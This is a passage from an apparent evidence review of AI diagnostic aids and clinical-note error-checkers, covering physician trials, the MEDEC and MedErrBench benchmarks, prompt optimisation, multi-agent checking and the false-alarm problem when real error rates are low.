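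Results were better in the second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). In it, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, for example whether to investigate a chance finding on a scan. Those with GPT-4 did better than those with standard tools alone, as NEJM Clinician also reports, scoring 6.5 percentage points higher and spending about two minutes longer on each case. They may have improved partly because the AI made them think for longer. If so, some of the benefit would disappear on a busy ward.

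In that trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same five cases to a newer model, o1-preview, it scored above 80%, roughly twice the score of the doctors with GPT-4. Five cases are very few, but the result suggests that the 2024 and 2025 trials understate what a current model could offer. It doesn't show how much a better model would improve doctors' decisions.

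A specialised diagnostic model shows the same pattern. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, had clinicians list up to ten possible diagnoses for difficult published cases. The correct diagnosis appeared on 44.4% of lists from clinicians with search tools and 51.7% of lists from clinicians who also had the AI. The AI's own lists included it 59.1% of the time, so clinicians would have done better still by copying them.

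Newer and more specialised software has not always produced a gain. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries. Each doctor first made a diagnosis unaided, then consulted either conventional search tools or Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system built on LLM. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results:

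| | Prof. Valmed | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before using the tool | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after using the tool | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Doctors using the AI improved about as much as those who searched, in less than half the time. They made no more mistakes per case, and saving almost two minutes is useful in itself, so Yesil Science's conclusion that the software only speeds up confident mistakes is too harsh. The trial also found signs of overconfidence and over-reliance on the AI. A hospital could reasonably buy such a tool to save time, but it would need other evidence to buy it as protection against errors.

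ALLIANCE also shows why a comparison group is necessary. Without one, the rise from 22.2% to 33.3% would have looked like a large benefit of AI, but ordinary searching produced the same rise. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, which had no such group, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed them on the same day with an LLM's suggestions. This design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

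### Why an accurate AI can add little

An AI can only help when it disagrees with the doctor, and then only if the doctor can tell which of them is right:

Change in correct diagnoses = (cases where only the AI is right × share where the doctor switches) − (cases where only the doctor is right × share where the doctor switches)

In a set of 100 invented cases, the doctor and the AI are both right in 45, only the AI is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 15 and neither is right in 15. Working alone, the doctor gets 60 right and the AI gets 70 right. If the doctor could always recognise the right answer when either of them had it, together they would get 85 right.

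The last column of the table shows what would happen if the AI were less accurate, as it might be on unfamiliar records. Both would be right in 30 cases, only the AI in 10 and only the doctor in 30. Working alone, the AI would get 40 cases right and the doctor would still get 60.

| How the doctor responds (invented values) | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Correct with good AI | Correct with weaker AI |
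|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ignores the AI | 20% | 20% | 62 | 56 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 70 | 40 |
| Judges each disagreement well | 80% | 20% | 77 | 62 |

The first row resembles the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which an AI that was much better than the doctors hardly changed their scores. The second row is the autonomous AI that Emanuel and Khosla recommend, and it beats the first row when the AI is good but is by far the worst option with the weaker AI. Only the third row does better than both the doctor and the AI, and it remains slightly better than the doctor alone when the AI gets worse.

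Doctors find it hard to judge an AI's suggestions in the cases where they most need help. A doctor who has never seen a rare disease has little basis for accepting or rejecting it when an AI suggests it. The AI's tone doesn't help, because LLMs still make things up confidently instead of expressing uncertainty, as NEJM Clinician points out. A flag is easier to judge when it refers to something the doctor can verify. When Penda's checker flagged anaemia, the clinician only had to look at the haemoglobin result. A flag that proposes a rare diagnosis based on a general pattern gives the doctor much less to check. A hospital can therefore expect more from a checker that cites the line in the record behind each flag.

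### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups and gave both groups advice from an LLM on six cases. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to assess its answers critically, and were free to ignore the advice.

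Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The quality of the advice therefore changed what doctors decided, even though they had all been trained. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the effect. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that doctors given flawed advice would have done better with no AI. Part of the difference may be the benefit of the correct advice the other doctors received.

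Half of the cases contained wrong advice, which is also a higher error rate than a good model would have on familiar notes. Doctors who saw errors that often in practice might become suspicious. When errors are rarer, each one may be more dangerous because doctors will have learned to trust the tool, as in the situation Wachter described.

Error-checkers should produce less automation bias than tools that diagnose first, because the doctor reaches a conclusion before the flag appears. They can still lead a doctor to abandon a correct decision. A hospital could measure this before launch by giving its own clinicians a few notes with deliberately false flags and counting how many of those flags they accept. The result would replace one of the guesses in the net benefit calculation.

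### Loss of skill

Even good AI advice may make doctors worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without the AI, and the study compared those done in the three months after its introduction with unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before.

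Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the fall did not come from beginners who had never learned to work alone.

The study did not assign patients at random, so the result has other possible explanations. The centres performed 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first (1,382, including those with AI), and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas regardless of AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period may also have differed from those in the first. A loss of skill within three months is plausible, but one study of this kind can't establish it.

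The result also may not apply fully to error-checkers. A colonoscopy system points at the polyp while the doctor is still searching, so the doctor gets less practice at searching. A clinician who uses a checker has to finish the note before receiving any help, and so keeps practising. Clinicians would lose some of that practice if they started writing hasty drafts and relying on the checker to find the problems. A hospital could test for this by switching the checker off for a random sample of notes and counting the errors in them over time. The same test would help show what happens when the system goes down.

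### What set cases leave untested

The journal cases include no healthy patients and none with a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, as they acknowledge. This is a serious gap for an error-checker, because most of the diagnoses it reads will be correct. Suppose a hospital's doctors make a diagnostic error in 15% of patients, as in the Swiss records, and the AI is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is. Suppose also that a simple checker flags every diagnosis that differs from the AI's own. Among 1,000 patients, the AI would know the right answer for 120 of the 150 whom doctors had misdiagnosed, but it would also dispute 170 of the 850 correct diagnoses. An AI can therefore beat doctors easily on hard cases and still be wrong in most of its disagreements with them on ordinary ones. A real checker would flag only the disagreements it had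 good reason to raise, but set cases don't test whether it can identify them.

Case selection can also make a test easier. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested an AI agent called MIRA on real hospital records covering eight diseases. Its diagnosis matched the one recorded at discharge in 88.9% of 574 cases overall, but in 98.6% of appendicitis cases and 72.4% of pneumonia cases. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of diseases, so a hospital that mostly admits older people with chest infections should expect a lower figure than one with a busy surgical unit.

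Journal cases are also easier than real ones because a doctor who knew the answer wrote each case and decided which details to include. Real notes contain copied text, abbreviations, contradictions and errors. In Microsoft's test, the gatekeeper returns a clear answer to every valid request, so the test leaves out problems such as lost laboratory samples. Tests on hospital records use messier notes, but their answer key is less reliable, because a discharge code may be wrong or may omit part of what was known when the patient arrived.

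These experiments also leave out real patients. The gatekeeper answers accurately and in clinical language, whereas a patient may forget a drug, play down a symptom or misunderstand the question. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. LLMs identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the written scenarios, but members of the public who acted out the same scenarios and asked the models for help identified one in less than 34.5%. People left out important details and did not always take up correct suggestions. A doctor would take the history more skilfully, but a checker depends entirely on what the doctor then writes down.

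Finally, the cases come from very few hospitals. The journal cases that Microsoft used are from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, according to Nori, Daswani and colleagues in *SDBench*, the benchmark's website. Microsoft's emergency records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess, also in Boston. MIRA's test used the same database, and Brodeur's emergency patients were at the same hospital. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these results about how an AI would handle another hospital's templates, units or language. Microsoft's next study will let patients talk to MAI-DxO directly and compare its assessments with physicians'. That should fill the gap in patient contact, but the study will also take place at Beth Israel Deaconess.

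## Tests with planted errors in exam texts and hospital notes

In most of the comparisons so far, an AI worked out a diagnosis or a plan from the patient's findings. Tests with planted errors are closer to an error-checker's job, because the AI has to judge someone else's finished text. MEDEC, the public collection introduced earlier, is one of the main tests of this kind. It contains both rewritten exam questions and real hospital notes, so it also gives some evidence on whether a checker that works on tidy text still works on hospital notes.

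### How the errors got into the texts

Each of the 3,848 texts in MEDEC is either correct or contains exactly one error. The error can be in the diagnosis, the management (the next step in care), the treatment, the choice of drug, or the organism named as the cause of an infection. Ben Abacha and colleagues chose these five types after looking at the most common topics in medical board exams.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from MedQA, a public set of exam questions. Each question describes a patient and offers several answers. Four annotators with medical backgrounds worked the right answer into the description to make a correct text, and a wrong answer to make an incorrect one. One question describes a newborn with swelling and tenderness over the left collarbone after a long labour. In the correct text, staff pin the baby's left sleeve to the shirt so the bone can heal. An incorrect version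 could have them operate instead, another of the exam's options.

The remaining 488 texts are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems in Seattle, written between 2009 and 2021. They summarise a patient's condition and give the reasons for treatment. Four medical students planted errors in 244 of them, usually by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. For example, a note might record a blood clot in the lung, a scan that showed the clot, and a blood thinner to treat it. A student could change the diagnosis to pneumonia, which would not fit the scan or the drug.

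The two methods produce different kinds of error. Nothing else in the text about the newborn rules out surgery, so a checker has to know how doctors treat a broken collarbone in a baby. A careful reader with modest medical knowledge could notice that the diagnosis in the hospital note does not fit the rest of the note. Both methods insert wrong information rather than remove correct information, so MEDEC is a weak test of whether a checker notices omissions, such as a needed test that nobody ordered.

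The collection's training set has 2,189 exam texts and no hospital notes. The test set has 597 exam texts and 328 hospital notes. Errors appear in 475 of these 925 test texts, so a program that flagged every text would be right 51% of the time, and accuracy scores should be compared with that baseline.

### Two doctors and the models of 2024

Ben Abacha and colleagues gave the test to two doctors and to the leading models of late 2024. The doctors judged 79.6% and 71.6% of their texts correctly. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, reached 70.2%, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 67.5%. The version published in 2025 added another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and the doctors still scored higher.

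These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one detail in them matters for any checker. o1-preview caught more errors of every type than either doctor, and yet it was less accurate than both. The paper blames false alarms without giving a specificity. It can be worked out from the figures that the paper does give:

1. The paper gives o1-preview's sensitivity for each type of error and the number of texts of each type. It caught 168 of 174 diagnosis errors, 157 of 168 management errors, 54 of 58 treatment errors, 55 of 57 drug errors and all 18 organism errors. That makes 452 of 475.
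2. An accuracy of 67.46% on 925 texts means 624 correct verdicts.
3. Of those 624 verdicts, 452 were errors caught. The other 172 must be correct texts that the model left unflagged.
4. The test set has 450 correct texts, so the specificity was 172 of 450, or 38%.

The same steps work for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They give only estimates for the doctors, because the doctors read only part of the test set and the calculation must assume that this part had the same mix of texts as the whole.

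| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 38% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 78% | 70.2% |
| Doctor 1 | about 81% | about 78% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | about 71% | about 72% | 71.6% |

o1-preview flagged 278 of the 450 correct texts. Its specificity is close to the 0.4 assumed for the new hospital in the net benefit example, where the checker barely broke even, and false flags crowd out true ones even more when errors are rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite weakness, missing more than a third of the errors but raising far fewer false alarms. The F1 score would rank o1-preview ahead, at 0.75 against 0.68, even though it gave more wrong verdicts.

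The false alarms also explain most of o1-preview's trouble with hospital notes. It judged 73% of the exam texts correctly but only 58% of the hospital notes (139 wrong verdicts on 328 notes). Since it missed only 23 errors in the entire test set, it caught most of the errors in the hospital notes, and at least 116 of the 139 wrong verdicts must have been false alarms on correct notes. If half of the hospital test notes were correct, as in the hospital collection as a whole, o1-preview flagged at least 71% of the correct ones. By the same reasoning, it flagged at most 57% of the correct exam texts.

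Some of those flags may have been right. MEDEC counts a hospital note as correct if no student planted an error in it, but a real note can easily contain a doctor's own mistake. If a checker flagged that mistake, the test would count the flag as false. Such mistakes are unlikely to account for over a hundred false flags, but they probably make the measured specificity on hospital notes somewhat too low.

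### Problems with the answer key

The exam texts have a different problem, because exam questions require the best answer and the second-best answer isn't always a mistake. One MEDEC text describes a 50-year-old woman who is weak, tired and pale, with heartburn, mild anaemia and a fast pulse. It then says that staff tested her stool for hidden blood. According to the answer key, this is an error and she should have had an endoscopy. Doctor 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet thought the text was correct. Doctor 1 wanted a follow-up to an earlier cervical biopsy, and most of the OpenAI models rewrote a sentence about her vitamin and iron supplements. None of the doctors or models gave the expected correction, and a hospital might well prefer a checker that didn't flag the stool test.

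Finding the erroneous sentence can be harder than judging whether a note contains an error. Doctor 1 correctly judged 76% of the hospital notes but identified the erroneous sentence, or correctly passed the note, in only 42%. Doctor 2's figures were 77% and 71%. The way the students planted the errors may partly explain the difficulty. If the diagnosis contradicts the scan, a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing which of the two the student changed. This ambiguity matters less for a checker in clinical use, because a clinician who sees both sentences can look up the scan.

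Scores for the corrections are even less reliable. Ben Abacha and colleagues used software to measure how similar each correction was to a reference sentence. In one text, the reference names Bruton agammaglobulinemia, an inherited immune disorder, and several models used its other name, X-linked agammaglobulinemia. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first at detecting errors but near the bottom at correcting them, at least partly because it added long explanations. Similarity to a reference sentence is a poor reason to choose or reject a checker, so the rest of this section deals mainly with detection.

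### A prompt optimised on exam texts

If a model's main fault is flagging too much, better instructions might fix it. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, tested this with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. They began with the basic MEDEC prompt, a short paragraph that describes the model as a skilled doctor, states that the text is either correct or contains one error, and instructs the model to check every sentence. They then used software to improve the prompt automatically.

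The method is called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. It uses one model to read the notes and another, the reflector, to rewrite the prompt. GPT-5 played both parts in the best result. The process repeats four steps:

1. The reading model checks a small batch of the exam training texts with the current prompt.
2. The software compares the answers with the key and writes feedback, including which sentence was wrong and what it should have said.
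3. The reflector studies the feedback and writes a new prompt.
4. The software tries the new prompt on 574 other exam texts, whose contents the reflector never sees. It keeps any prompt that does better than the others on at least one of these texts, so that later rounds can combine the strengths of several prompts.

At the end, the researchers took the prompt with the best overall score on those 574 texts. The process did not change the model's weights, and the reflector was no longer needed. No hospital notes were used in the process, so results on the 328 hospital test notes show whether instructions learned from one kind of text help with another.

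The table gives accuracy for the doctors and some of the models. The figures for the doctors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from the original MEDEC study.

| | Exam texts | Hospital notes | All test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5, basic prompt | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, optimised prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
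| Claude Sonnet 4.5, basic prompt | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, basic prompt | 63.5% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, optimised prompt | 67.3% | 70.1% | 68.3% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-5 scored 57.6% on hospital notes, the same as o1-preview had scored with that prompt about a year earlier. The optimised prompt raised GPT-5's score by 15 percentage points on the hospital notes and by about 10 on the exam texts.

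GPT-5 with the optimised prompt scored slightly higher than both doctors on exam texts and lower than both on hospital notes. Its lead over Doctor 1 on exam texts was a third of a percentage point, or about two texts in 597, and chance alone could move its score by about three points in either direction. On the 328 hospital notes, chance could move its score by about five points, which is more than the gap to either doctor. These results suggest that the model performed about as well as the better doctor on exam texts, and about as well as either doctor or slightly worse on hospital notes.

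The comparison with doctors on MEDEC is also weak because it included only two doctors, who differed by 12 points on the exam texts. They read 569 of the 925 test texts, and the results show that they read somewhat different selections. Doctor 1 caught 72.7% of the wrong-organism errors and Doctor 2 caught 42.9%. The test set has 18 such errors, so these percentages are possible only if Doctor 1 read 11 of them and Doctor 2 read seven or 14.

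The evidence that GPT-5 does worse on hospital notes than on exam texts is much stronger. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower on hospital notes with the basic prompt and almost nine points lower with the optimised one, and both differences are too large to be due to chance. A hospital that had seen only the optimised prompt's 81.6% accuracy on exam texts would have expected about 18 wrong verdicts per 100 notes, but would have got 27.

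### What the new prompt changed

The optimised prompt is more than a page long, and much of the added text discourages flagging. It includes instructions to be conservative, to correct only what is clearly wrong by standard medical knowledge, and to accept any reasonable variation in practice. For instance, choosing either of two suitable scans for an injured blood vessel is not an error. The prompt also includes a few medical facts, such as which bacterium most often infects the valves on the right side of the heart.

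Myles and colleagues found that models with the basic prompt flagged far too much. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged 76.2% of the correct exam texts. After optimisation, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 both passed many more correct texts and missed only slightly more errors. The gain therefore came largely from trading a little sensitivity for much more specificity. Penda's team made a similar trade by hand when they relaxed the standard for gaps in a patient's history.

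This probably also explains why a prompt learned from exam texts helped even more on hospital notes. If GPT-5 was over-flagging hospital notes as badly as o1-preview had, the prompt had more false alarms to remove there. An instruction to leave reasonable decisions alone applies to notes in any format. The few medical facts in the prompt probably mattered little, since most of the notes would not have involved them.

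Other parts of the prompt suit the benchmark more than a hospital. One instruction is to ignore measurements that are split across two lines, such as "mm" on one and "Hg" on the next. These splits come from how MEDEC cuts texts into sentences, and a hospital's notes will have different quirks. Another line repeats that a text contains at most one error, so a checker with this prompt would report only one of three mistakes in a real record. A hospital would have to rewrite both lines, and the new prompt would be untested.

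Optimisation also helped some models that a hospital could run on its own computers, without sending patient records to an outside company. Qwen3-14B rose from 55.3% to 70.1% on hospital notes, close to the tuned GPT-5. GPT-5 can write the prompt for a smaller model using only public exam texts, and the hospital then needs only the smaller model. The two smallest Qwen models stayed at about 50% on hospital notes, no better than guessing.

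Myles and colleagues point out that a prompt is easier to inspect than a model's weights. Clinicians can read it before the hospital uses it and change it when practice changes, but they can't tell from reading it how a model will respond. Nobody could have predicted from the text alone that the prompt would raise scores by 10 points on one kind of note and 15 on another.

### Whether format explains the gap

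AI checkers don't always lose accuracy when they move from exam texts to hospital notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored nine points higher on hospital notes than on exam texts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored seven points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the basic prompt also did slightly better on hospital notes than GPT-5 with the optimised prompt. Doctor 2 also found the hospital notes easier.

Hospital notes are thus not simply harder than exam texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged much less than o1-preview overall, so one possible explanation is that models that flag too readily do worse on hospital notes, while more cautious models do better. The result for GPT-5 fits this explanation, since it improved most on hospital notes once its prompt told it to be conservative. But the comparison covers only a few models, and Myles and colleagues optimised prompts only for GPT-5 and the Qwen family, so their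 results don't show whether prompt optimisation would also help Claude.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of format in any case, because several other things change along with it:

- **The kind of error.** A hospital error contradicts two other parts of the note, while an exam error may be detectable only with medical knowledge. A model that is good at spotting contradictions could do better on hospital notes despite the format.
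- **Earlier exposure.** The exam questions and their answers are public, so a model may have met them in training. Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest this as a reason for o1-preview's lower score on the hospital notes, which outsiders can obtain only by signing an agreement.
- **The patients.** One of the three Seattle hospital systems treats only cancer, and exam writers choose cases to cover the whole of medicine.
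- **The labels.** The untouched hospital notes may contain real mistakes, and the exam texts include "errors" that are reasonable care.

A better experiment would change only the format. Researchers could plant errors in a set of hospital notes, then have clinicians rewrite each note as exam-style prose, keeping the facts and errors the same. If a model did worse on the original notes, the layout and writing style would be the cause. Researchers could also plant exam-type errors in hospital notes and contradictions in exam texts, to separate the effect of the type of error from that of the type of text.

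For a hospital choosing between models, the reversal in ranking matters more than its cause. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 scored nearly 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exam texts but 14 points lower on hospital notes. A hospital that chose GPT-5 based on the exam texts would have bought the worse checker for the Seattle notes. MEDEC does not show whether that hospital's own notes resemble those from Seattle.

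### Errors in English, Chinese and Arabic

Data format also includes language, and MEDEC is entirely in English. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test with 1,024 texts in English, 1,000 in Chinese and 482 in Arabic. It uses MEDEC's five types of error and adds five more: misread laboratory values and mistakes about physiology, anatomy, tissue samples and epidemiology. About half of the texts contain an error.

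Most of the texts in MedErrBench again started as exam questions. An LLM turned each question into two short notes, one with the right answer and one with a wrong one. Native speakers of each language removed anything the LLM had invented, and two clinicians reviewed every text. Where the exams had no examples of a type of error, clinicians supplied cases from practice. So although MedErrBench covers three languages, a hospital can learn little from it about how a model handles real notes in any of them.

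These are the detection accuracies of some of the models:

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5 | 77.9% | 75.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2% | 73.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.4% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 54.3% | 60.5% | 55.2% |

No model came first in all three languages. MedGemma, which Google trained specially on medical material, was no better than the general models. GPT-4o scored higher in Arabic than in the other two languages, although it was surely trained on far more English, probably because the Arabic texts are easier. The researchers rated 65% of the English questions as hard but only 16% of the Arabic ones, and most of the Arabic questions test recall of a single fact. The Arabic test set has only 97 texts, so chance could move a score by about 10 points either way.

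Ma and colleagues machine-translated the Chinese texts into English and Arabic to compare languages on the same medical content. Most models did worse on both translations, and their scores fell most in Arabic. Clumsy translation may explain some of the drop, but this comparison is still better evidence than the scores in the table that language itself affects a checker. A hospital that keeps records in Arabic shouldn't rely on results in English.

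ALLaM-7B, a model built for Arabic, scored 7.2% in Arabic and 2.9% in English on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%. Scores this far below chance probably mean that the model failed to answer in the form the scoring software expects, rather than that it made medical mistakes. The researchers tried three different prompts, and the scores averaged 8.3%. A hospital would notice such a failure on the first day, unlike a fall from 80% to 70%.

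Although experts had designed the test carefully, the clinicians also found problems with about 12% of the Arabic texts and 5% to 6.5% of the Chinese ones. In the Arabic texts, the procedures were often out of date or the corrections unsuitable. In the Chinese texts, the most common problem was that units of measurement did not match normal clinical usage.

### Several AI agents checking the same note

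Another way to improve a checker is to have several copies of a model read the same note, as in *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two agents, which are copies with different prompts, each decide whether the note contains an error and give their reasoning and a confidence score. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a third agent reads both arguments and decides. The system finds the sentence containing the error in the same way, and a final agent writes the correction.

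The best version used Doubao-1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and scored 77.0% on the MEDEC test set, close to GPT-5 with the optimised prompt. Doubao-1.5 alone scored 69.6%. Weaker models gained more, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, rising from 58.9% to 71.3%.

The debate between agents contributed less than the design suggests. Gemini's detection accuracy rose from 58.9% to 68.8% without any debate when the researchers had one agent find the error and a separate agent correct it. The third agent was also poor at settling disagreements. With Doubao, the first two agents disagreed on 107 of the 925 texts, and the third chose correctly in 50 of them, slightly worse than chance.

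The disagreements could still be useful in a hospital. When the two Doubao agents agreed, they were right 80% of the time. A checker could flag a note only when both agents find an error, and either send disagreements to a pharmacist or senior doctor or drop them. The extra agents increased Gemini's processing time from 1.6 to 7 seconds per note, which is acceptable if the check runs while the clinician is still typing elsewhere in the record.

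The corrections were much weaker than the detection. Two clinicians rated samples of the corrections from 0 to 3, and Gemini's average score was 48% of the maximum with the full system and 43% without it. This supports using such tools to flag problems and leaving clinicians to decide what the note should say.

MedGuards also raised most scores in the three languages of MedErrBench. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 52.9% to 80.8% in English and from 65.5% to 81.5% in Chinese, although GPT-4o-mini's score fell slightly in Arabic. The size of the English gain is doubtful because the MedErrBench paper reports 58.7% for DeepSeek-V3 alone on the same texts. The two papers come from largely the same group, and the only obvious explanation for the six-point gap is that the prompts or settings differed. Small leads in any of these tables are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

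Ma and colleagues report a single MEDEC score for all 925 texts, which is the more serious gap for a hospital. Almost two thirds of the texts are exam texts, so a system could improve greatly on those, get slightly worse on hospital notes, and still score higher overall.

### Scores for newer models

The same weakness is worse in public rankings of medical AI. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models through 30 medical tests, including MEDEC. The researchers wanted tests that anyone could repeat without signing an agreement, and their version of MEDEC has only the 597 exam texts and none of the Seattle notes.

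GPT-5.2 ranked first and GPT-5.1 second on the group of open-ended tasks that includes MEDEC. Other LLMs graded the answers, and the overall ranking is based on win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that each model won. GPT-5.2 won 64% of its comparisons, which does not mean it caught 64% of errors. A model could have a high win rate while flagging far too many correct notes if the other models did the same. Calculating net benefit requires sensitivity and specificity, which a win rate does not provide.

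High scores on the exam texts will also become harder to interpret, because developers can train new models on MEDEC's training texts, which Warner and colleagues packaged for this purpose. Such training is legitimate and may produce better checkers. But the training set contains 2,189 exam texts, a little over half of them with a planted error, and no hospital notes. A model trained on it is likely to be good at finding planted errors in exam texts. If a vendor quotes a MEDEC score, the hospital should ask for the result on the 328 Seattle notes alone.

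## Tests on real patient records and the problem of false alarms

Half of the hospital notes in the MEDEC benchmark contain a planted error, but errors are rare in real hospital records. Reviewers also disagree about which real notes contain errors, and a record often leaves out the reason for a decision that looks wrong. A checker can therefore score well on planted errors and still raise mostly false alarms in a hospital.

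### The arithmetic of rare errors

On MEDEC, o1-preview had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of 38%. If 500 of 1,000 notes contain an error, a checker with those figures raises 475 true flags and 310 false ones, so about 60% of its flags are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 contain an error, it raises about 48 true flags and 590 false ones, so only 7 or 8 flags in 100 are right. Its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but there are far more error-free notes for it to flag by mistake.

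The general formula, where the error rate is the share of notes that contain an error, is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × error rate) / (sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate))

The same calculation is easier with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a note contains an error by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which for this checker is 0.95 / 0.62, or about 1.5. At a 5% error rate, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 19 to only about 1.5 to 19, so a clinician learns very little from it. If specificity were 95%, a flag would multiply the odds by 19, raising them to even, and half of all flags would be right.

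Real error rates depend on the setting and on what counts as an error. The Swiss reviewers found a diagnostic error in 15% of hospital patients. Using a similar definition, *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) reported errors in 4.3% of 2,057 consultations at English general practices. About 1% of radiology reports seem to contain mistakes that a proofreader could catch. The table gives the share of flags that would be right at each rate.

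| Share of records with an error | 95% sensitivity, 38% specificity | 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (typical planted-error test) | 60.5% | 95.0% |
| 15% (Swiss hospital patients) | 21.3% | 77.0% |
| 4.3% (English GP consultations) | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| 1% (radiology reports) | 1.5% | 16.1% |

The Swiss figure is per patient. A hospital stay produces many notes, most of them unrelated to the mistake, so if a checker reads every note, well under 15% of them will contain an error.

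### Proofreading radiology reports

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool*, tested GPT-4 on both planted and real errors. It caught 84% of the interpretive errors they planted in head CT reports and 89% of the factual ones, while human readers caught 33% to 69% of the factual ones. They then gave it 10,000 unaltered reports that physicians had considered free of errors. GPT-4 found 96 real errors, but only about 5% of its flags were right, which implies roughly 1,800 false flags and a specificity of around 80%. That specificity would look respectable in a test where half the reports contained errors. Some planted-error tests can't reveal this problem. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, scored models only on reports that contained an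 error, so they could not count false alarms.

The same lead author then tried to cut the false flags. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, took 1,000 reports from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database behind several of the diagnostic comparisons. They chose 250 each of X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI reports, none of which physicians had marked as erroneous, and compared three set-ups:

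1. In the one-step version, OpenAI's o3 reads the whole report. A single prompt tells it to look for errors and discard doubtful ones.
2. In the two-step version, a small model that costs about a hundredth as much per word first strips the report down to its findings and conclusions. o3 then checks what is left.
3. In the three-step version, o3 lists possible errors after the same clean-up, and a separate prompt makes it re-examine each one.

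Two physicians screened every flag, and two radiologists made the final decision.

| | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Two steps | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Three steps | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The three-step version raised 59% fewer false flags than the one-step version and still found every error that the others found. Most of the improvement came from the re-examination. Specificity, which can be estimated closely because almost all the reports were correct, rose from about 82% to about 92.5%, but five out of six flags were still wrong.

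Some of the early false flags were obvious mistakes. The one-step version treated two different comparison dates, one in the header and one in the text, as a contradiction. Both simpler versions flagged a report for describing a liver as normal in shape while also listing lesions in it. In a sample of 30 false flags from the three-step version, 16 were for acceptable wording and 13 were for conflicts that the report did not support. The share of false flags about wording rose from 40% to 53%, but the number of these flags fell by nearly half because there were far fewer flags overall.

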